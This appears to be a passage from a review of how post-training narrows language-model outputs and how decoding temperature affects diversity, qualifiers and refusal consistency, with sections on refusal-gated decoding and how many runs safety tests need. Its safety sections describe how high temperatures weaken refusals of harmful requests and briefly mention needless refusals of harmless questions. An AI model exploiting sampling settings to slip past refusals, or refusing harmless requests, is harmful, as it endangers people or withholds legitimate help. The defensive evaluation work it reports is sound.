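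On story prompts, the Think model's vocabulary and phrasing became more varied than the base model's, but the distance in meaning between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A user who compared only the wording might miss this loss and conclude that the model had become more creative.

Mode collapse also reduces the benefit of voting among samples. On the school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model's by only 0.4 points. On TruthfulQA, voting slightly lowered accuracy, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to models converging on the misconceptions that the questions tend to elicit. But voting also lowered the base model's accuracy, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so mode collapse cannot be the only cause.

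The narrowing can be worse in larger models. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked for stories and had another model label features such as the location and the main character's name. The stories became more varied with model size among the base models but less varied among the instruction-tuned ones. Models that fitted the fine-tuning data more closely, or were trained on more of it, were also less diverse.

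### Diversity among good answers

Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers. If a base model gives three different wrong answers and one right one, and the post-trained model always gives the right one, diversity has fallen but the model has improved. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity again on six sets of tasks, using only the correct outputs.

When Karouzos and colleagues excluded incorrect outputs, less than 10% of the original loss of diversity remained on HumanEval programming problems, 38% on MBPP programming problems, and 57% to 64% on mathematics problems. On tasks with checkable formatting instructions, 83% remained, so most of the narrowing there was among acceptable responses. The Think models kept more diversity among correct answers than the Instruct models, even though they had lost more during fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues also cite Shypula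 and colleagues (2025) as finding that preference-tuned models retain more diversity than base models when only high-quality outputs are counted.

Summaries have no single correct answer, so the researchers could not separate the losses in this way and instead used GPT-4.1 mini to judge quality. On XSum, a set of news articles with very short summaries, the judge preferred the base model's summary to the reference summary 27% of the time and the final Instruct model's 95% of the time. Over the same training, the distance in meaning between summaries of the same article fell by 82%. The summaries probably became better for readers overall, but a general quality score does not show whether the preferred summaries kept the limits stated in the articles.

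Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first and concluded that this restored no diversity. Their detailed results support this conclusion for most tasks, but not for summaries.

| Summaries of | Base model | Final Think model | Final Think model without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
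| News articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

The figures are average distances in meaning. Diversity roughly doubled on all three sets, but quality fell sharply. On CNN/DailyMail, the judge preferred the Think model's summary to the reference 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it. Some of the restored diversity may therefore come from worse summaries.

### Why raising the temperature does not undo it

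In the idealized case, temperature can exactly reverse typicality bias. If training has raised the probability of every whole output to the power 3, sampling whole outputs at T = 3 raises them to the power 1/3 and returns probabilities of 77% and 23% to their original 60% and 40%. This works only if the outputs have equal true quality. Otherwise, T = 3 also weakens the model's learned preference for better answers.

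Deployed systems apply temperature to each token, and there is no reason to expect real training to sharpen every probability by the same power. Suppose a model gives "Dulaglutide" a probability of about 0.77 and "In" about 0.23, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.1%. At T = 3, the nonsensical tokens together get 97% of the probability. In the idealized case, training would have made these tokens so improbable that T = 3 only restored their base-model probabilities.

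Raising the temperature cannot restore a ranking that post-training has reversed. If a base model can either include or omit a qualifier, and post-training lowers the probability of including it from 0.6 to 0.1, no temperature will raise that probability back above 0.5.

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked 12 post-trained models to draw random numbers from named probability distributions, such as a Poisson distribution with a given average. They compared the original models, sampled at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5, with versions fine-tuned for this kind of sampling and run at T = 1. The table shows the share of responses that contained a valid number.

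| Model | Original, T = 1 | Original, T = 1.5 | Original, T = 2 | Fine-tuned, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 95.5% | 95.5% | 91.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 77.9% | 17.7% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.6% | 24.5% | 2.0% | 89.2% |

At T = 3, no original model produced more than 30% valid responses. The valid numbers also fitted the requested distributions poorly. For Qwen3-14B, a measure of the distance between the valid numbers and the target distribution fell only from 0.246 at T = 1 to 0.209 at T = 3, compared with 0.097 after fine-tuning. Baldelli and colleagues also picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, which no user could do. Even with this advantage, ten of the 12 models did worse than both of their fine-tuned versions.

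This experiment shows that temperature can do little to correct a distribution, but it did not test whether temperature restores diversity that post-training removed. The models were already post-trained, and their base versions might also have been poor at drawing random numbers. Karouzos and colleagues cite Verine and colleagues (2025) as finding that temperature cannot recover diversity lost in training. Karouzos and colleagues checked the effect of temperature only on the base model, whose diversity was 11% lower at T = 0.6 than at its recommended settings. The Think line lost far more diversity, 62%, in supervised fine-tuning.

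### When instructions stop working

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found that post-training can make direct instructions less effective at recovering a suppressed answer. Such instructions are an alternative to changing the temperature, which alters a model's text without specifying what it should write.

The researchers used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side at a time and tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, topics they had left out of the training. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. The researchers call this default collapse. It also appeared with preference optimization in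 GPT-4.1 mini and with reinforcement learning in Llama 3.1, and it carried over to answers the models wrote in their own words.

As training continued, the models also became worse at following explicit instructions to take the other side. The decline was larger when the penalty for diverging from the base model was weaker, as the reward formula implies. Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Further training the models only to identify the matching answer restored much of their ability to follow these instructions and left their default view mostly unchanged.

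If post-training similarly favored claims without qualifiers, an instruction to state a study's limits might also be less effective. Dierking and colleagues tested values rather than qualifiers and deliberately made the training one-sided, so the size of any such effect in a commercial model is unknown.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several responses with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. A collapsed model still returns its most typical response, but a typical list of five jokes contains different jokes. The researchers argue that the stated probabilities can also approximate the distribution that the model learned before post-training.

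*Verbalized Sampling* reports that the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did and improved human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity without reducing factual accuracy or safety. More capable models generally benefited more. Much of the diversity therefore survived post-training, though ordinary prompts did not bring it out.

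The stated probabilities may not be the reason verbalized sampling increases variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage, while the original verbalized sampling prompt reached 77.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Springer and colleagues likewise found that asking for several stories in one response increased variety, but not enough to match base models.

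Asking a model for five versions of a research summary might bring out a qualifier that the most typical version omits. Someone would still have to choose among the versions, and a method that worked for jokes might produce only five paraphrases of the same broad claim.

### Changing the training

Several groups have changed the training itself:

- GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards of all outputs above a quality threshold so that the optimum makes them equally probable. In the dulaglutide example, the qualified claim would receive a bonus of b × ln 1.5, which exactly cancels the bare claim's head start. They report better quality and diversity in both language models and models that generate molecules.
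- Springer and colleagues add short descriptions of topic and content to the documents used in pretraining, the base model's original training on text. They then prevent post-training from changing how the model predicts these descriptions. The finished model writes a description first and then a response to match it. This reduced the loss of diversity by a factor of up to six compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and on stories a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap with its base version.
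- Baldelli and colleagues trained models on random draws from mathematical distributions. The benefit carried over to requests such as naming a random city. Across 100 samples per request, the share of distinct answers rose from 11% to 49% for Qwen3-14B.
- Dierking and colleagues let developers specify how often each view should appear and then maximize reward within that limit.

These methods can have serious side effects. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on a sample of 100 school mathematics problems fell from 62% to 2% after Baldelli and colleagues' main form of fine-tuning, although Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose slightly.

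Greater diversity also doesn't guarantee fidelity to the source. When the source requires a qualifier, making the qualified and unqualified claims equally probable helps if the model usually omits the qualifier, but hurts if the model already includes it 90% of the time. Rewarding summaries that keep the source's stated limits would be a more direct way to preserve scope, since the reward formula magnifies that preference just as it does any other.

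### The scope of claims after post-training

If post-training works like a built-in low temperature, decoding at a low temperature sharpens the distribution further, because the two exponents multiply. If post-training raises the base model's probabilities to the power 3, sampling at T = 0.5 behaves like raising them to the power 6. The table shows the chance that a single qualifier appears.

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
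|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, qualifier less likely than not | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| Same model after post-training | 23% | 8% | 0% |
| Base model, qualifier more likely than not | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| Same model after post-training | 77% | 92% | 100% |

Typicality bias alone does not change the greedy output when the only choice is whether to include a qualifier. Post-training can still change that output if raters prefer the less likely option strongly enough to make it the more likely one, or if the bias penalizes a qualified claim whose probability is split among many wordings. In either case, sampling at low temperature repeats the level of qualification that post-training made typical.

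That level could be too low or too high. Peters and Chin-Yee found large differences between models, and Liao and colleagues found unsupported qualifications in recent OpenAI models. We would expect both results if developers had trained different habits into their models, but they don't prove it, because the models also differ in size, pretraining and other respects. If post-training does set these habits, lowering the temperature would make each model show its own habit more consistently, whether that is making broad claims or being needlessly cautious.

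None of these comparisons directly tested whether post-training sets the level of qualification. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much summaries of the same text differed from one another, but those differences shrink whether all the summaries keep a qualifier or all of them drop it. Researchers could test the question directly by having the Olmo 3 base model and each later released version summarize the same abstracts at several temperatures, then counting the qualifiers that remain. If post-training sets the level of qualification, the greedy summaries should change from one training stage to the next, and lowering the temperature should bring each version's sampled summaries closer to its own greedy ones.

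## Safety tests and settings in deployed systems

Developers use post-training to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Decoding settings can change the probability of a refusal, just as they can for a qualifier, so a safety test at one temperature may not show how a model behaves at another. However, users can't set the temperature on many recent commercial models.

### How randomness affects refusals

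Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time at T = 1, and the choice depends on its first token. At T = 2 it would refuse 75% of the time, and under greedy decoding it would always refuse. If it refused a different request only 10% of the time at T = 1, it would refuse 25% of the time at T = 2 and never under greedy decoding. Raising the temperature therefore reduces refusals where the model usually refuses, but adds them where it usually complies.

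In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how consistently four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters refuse harmful requests. Each model received 876 requests five times at each of four temperatures. An AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests that received more than one label across the five runs.

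| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| T = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The average rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1, but many of the changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer. Over all 20 runs of each request, 24.9% of requests received more than one label, or 11.4% when partial answers counted as refusals.

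Much of the variation also came from requests for copyrighted text. In a closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B with a different judge, 14.3% of requests were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 runs received the same label. Larsen's counts imply that about 100 of these roughly 125 requests concerned copyright. All 15 requests about self-harm were stable.

Lower temperatures made refusals more consistent but did not reduce compliance. Full compliance was least common at T = 1. Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature may have been too incoherent to engage with the request. Randomness may also have led the models to refuse some requests they usually answered.

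Reasoning is another inference setting that affects refusals. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three DeepSeek-R1 models were much less safe when they reasoned step by step before answering than when reasoning was off. The researchers then trained six reasoning models to decide whether to refuse before they started reasoning. Before this training, the models failed to refuse between 26% and 67% of a set of 313 harmful prompts, compared with between 3% and 7% afterwards.

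### Refusal-gated decoding

High temperatures can make creative writing more varied, and truncation sampling helps to keep the text coherent. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, propose a way to use such temperatures without losing the refusals that greedy decoding would give. It works as follows:

1. The model starts a greedy answer. After each token, a program compares the text so far with a list of refusal openings, such as "I'm sorry, but I".
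2. If the text stops matching every opening on the list, the program discards it and samples a new answer to the original prompt at the high temperature.
3. If the text matches a complete refusal opening, the model finishes the greedy answer and the program returns it.

The check compares the start of an answer with a list of refusal openings, which combines common ones with others that the researchers collected from each model's refusals. If an answer starts with "I", it could still become a refusal, so the check continues. An answer that starts with "Once upon a time" stops matching almost immediately, so the model loses little time on it. The check can be short because refusals tend to start the same way. On one benchmark, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I".

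Howard and colleagues tested seven models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling preserved an average of 91.9% of the refusals seen under greedy decoding, and refusal-gated decoding preserved 98.3%. They also drew ten samples for each prompt that a model had refused under greedy decoding. With ordinary sampling, 14.5% to 38.2% of these prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. With refusal-gated decoding, 1.5% to 11.9% did.

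These failures seem to cluster on certain prompts. If every prompt refused under greedy decoding had the same 8.1% chance of failure in each sample, 57% of them would have at least one failure in ten samples. The actual figures are lower, partly because they count only coherent responses, and probably also because the models refuse most of these prompts consistently and the rest less reliably.

For prompts that the models answered, the check added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time. Generating a full greedy answer first preserved about as many refusals but nearly doubled the response time. A variant that first tries to predict a refusal from the model's internal state, before the model has written anything, added at most 0.5%.

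In some tests, separate safety classifiers preserved about as many refusals as refusal-gated decoding, but they also flagged many prompts that the models would have answered. On one benchmark, a classifier called Shieldstral kept high-temperature sampling for only 47% to 60% of the answered prompts. Refusal-gated decoding kept it for at least 98.1% on every benchmark, so it interfered much less with the variety that users of high temperatures want.

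The method's main limitation is that it preserves the model's greedy decision whether or not that decision is right. It repeats needless refusals of harmless questions and gives no protection when the greedy answer to a harmful request is to comply. It can also miss unusually worded refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B, it missed 20.3% of greedy refusals and sampled new answers to those prompts. About a fifth of the new answers were not refusals, so the model lost 4.3% of its greedy refusals overall.

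The comparison with ordinary sampling covers only prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, so the number of refusals can only fall or stay the same under sampling. Fastowski and colleagues' test of factual answers was one-sided in the same way. This design suits a method for preserving greedy refusals, but it can't show whether sampling makes a model less safe overall. That would also require counting the harmful prompts that a model answers under greedy decoding but refuses when sampled.

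### How many runs a safety test needs

Safety tests that use greedy decoding can miss rare failures. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt 1% of the time and otherwise refuses. If the first token decides the outcome, greedy decoding will never produce the dangerous answer, however often testers repeat the run. A million requests with that prompt at T = 1 would produce about 10,000 dangerous answers.

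The chance of seeing the failure at least once in n independent runs at T = 1 is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Runs | Chance of seeing the failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 299 | 95% |

The last row comes from solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99, or 298.1. For small failure rates, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is about 3 divided by the rate, so a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers requires about 3,000 runs.

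The same formula shows that a few clean runs are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If a model refuses a prompt five times out of five, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, because a model with that rate would pass all five runs about 5% of the time.

Testers also need to use the temperature that users will get. At T = 0.5, the 1% failure would occur in only about 0.01% of answers, and testers would need about 29,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A developer who tested at that temperature and deployed the model at T = 1 would greatly underestimate the risk.

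Repeated runs matter less for estimating an average failure rate over many prompts. If a model has a 1% chance of failing on each of 1,000 prompts, running each prompt once at the deployed temperature will produce about ten failures. Larsen warns that evaluators using different random seeds, which determine the random draws, could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. That could happen with a single prompt or with two closely matched models, but overall rates are steadier. In the closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, the model fully complied in 5.9% of runs. Across 876 requests, random draws would give that figure a standard error of at most √(0.059 × 0.941 ÷ 876), or 0.8 percentage points.

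For judgments about individual requests, Larsen calculated how often the most common label from a few runs of Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common label from all five runs at the same temperature.

| Temperature | One run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| T = 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| T = 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| T = 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

Larsen concludes that one run is enough for greedy decoding, three for low temperatures and more for higher ones. This is reasonable advice for finding a model's usual response, but not its rare failures. A model that refuses a request four times and complies once is labelled "refusal", which hides the failure a safety test should find. The 98.7% figure suggests that one greedy run predicts other greedy runs well, but a user at T = 1 may get a different response.

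The AI judge can add variation of its own. Larsen ran the Claude judge at its default temperature of 1. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses at T = 0 for each of 154 requests, but the judge's labels still differed for nine of those requests. Lowering the judge's temperature might reduce this noise, but it would not correct a judge that consistently mislabels a response.

### Why greedy answers can still differ

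Greedy decoding often produced different responses to the same request in Larsen's experiment. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text in all five greedy runs for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. The labels changed far less often, so most of these differences were in the wording rather than in whether the model refused.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 4 to 1,000 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

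*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave the same result every time. The paper rejects the common assumption that the order of addition varies in language models because the processor's parallel parts finish at unpredictable times.

The main cause is that servers process several users' requests together in batches. Batch size varies with how busy the server is, and it affects how the software divides up and orders the additions. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at different times, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

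Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, but the model could also produce either a true statement or a false one if their probabilities were nearly equal.

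The researchers then changed the software so that it always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change also made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version of the changed software took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, while the standard software took 26. The researchers had not tried hard to optimize their version, so the gap could shrink.

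A commercial service may respond differently to the same request even when the random seed is fixed. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes repeating a response from a fixed seed as a "best effort" and does not guarantee identical output.

Repeatable output helps engineers reproduce a reported failure and check whether they have fixed it. But a repeatable answer can still be wrong, as in the "Sydney" example, and repeatability hides the disagreement between samples that might have revealed the model's uncertainty.

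### Which models still accept a temperature

Leading developers now restrict temperature on many of their reasoning models. The rules in the table come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. The row on the two Gemini Flash models relies on Schmalbach's *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature*, which reports on Google's migration guide.

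| Models | Can developers of applications set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | They should leave it out, because some values cause an error |
| Gemini 3 | Yes, but Google strongly recommends the default of 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | They can send a value, but the model ignores it |

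Open-weight models are different because whoever runs one can choose any decoding rule.

Companies gradually tightened restrictions on the decoding settings of commercial models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user listed temperature as working with the chat version of GPT-5. Another got an error after setting temperature to 0.1 for GPT-5 nano, which accepted only the default of 1. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic told developers to set temperature or top-p but not both. With Claude Fable 5.1, any value other than the default caused an error, according to LiteLLM, software that connects applications to different companies' models.

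Google says it optimized Gemini 3's reasoning for the default temperature. It warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. The warning about loops is consistent with Pipis and colleagues' results with other reasoning models. Google's guidance conflicts with the common advice to lower the temperature when accuracy matters, although Google acknowledges that adjusting the temperature often helped with earlier models.

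For some reasoning models, OpenAI and Anthropic offer an "effort" setting instead of temperature. Effort controls how much a model reasons before answering. It does not sharpen or flatten the token probabilities, so people who use these models can't follow Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to write high-stakes summaries at T = 0.

OpenAI also tells developers to stop requesting token probabilities when reasoning is on. Applications that follow this guidance can't use those probabilities to estimate confidence from a single answer. They can still ask the same question several times and compare the answers, but this takes more computation. The contrastive decoding rules and refusal-gated decoding need control over each token, which an ordinary request to a hosted model does not provide.

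Sometimes a setting has no effect and the user gets no warning. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, ignores the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7. The developers of home-generative-agent, a home automation program, found that it had been sending Gemini 3 models a temperature of 0.2, against Google's advice, with no sign of this in the logs. They concluded that every installation with the default Gemini settings had been performing worse than it could. But the program's default model was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which, if Schmalbach is right, ignores the temperature, so the low setting may have had no effect.

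People who use chat applications often have even less information. On the chat websites in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, a user who noticed overgeneralized summaries could change the prompt or the model but not the temperature.

### The case for and against temperature as a safety control

Anyone running an open-weight model can use temperature as a simple safety control. Changing it takes one line of code and affects the next request, and the operator can log the value for auditors. In Larsen's experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 more than halved the share of requests with inconsistent labels. An application that needs very high temperatures could add refusal-gated decoding, which increases response time by a few percent.

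The main argument against relying on greedy decoding is that consistent behavior is not necessarily safe. Greedy decoding can make a model comply every time with a harmful request that it would otherwise sometimes refuse. Larsen's results also show that the most consistent model isn't necessarily the most cautious. Gemma 3 12B had the most consistent labels overall but refused only 78.5% of the time, while Qwen 3 8B was less consistent and refused 92.5% of the time.

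The choice of model can also matter as much as the temperature. Qwen 3 8B's labels varied almost as often at T = 0 as Gemma's did at T = 1. Requiring every application to use the same low temperature would therefore produce different levels of consistency across models, and could cause some reasoning models to loop. Chen and colleagues' results show that training can have much larger effects on refusals.

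For hosted models, a log is weaker evidence because it records the temperature the application requested, which the service may have ignored. An auditor would need the developer or the service to report the temperature the model actually used.

When a developer fixes the temperature, users can no longer weaken refusals by raising it. Safety tests also become easier to interpret, because testers and users get the same setting. But outside researchers cannot measure the effects of other temperatures. Larsen and Howard and colleagues tested only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for leading commercial models.
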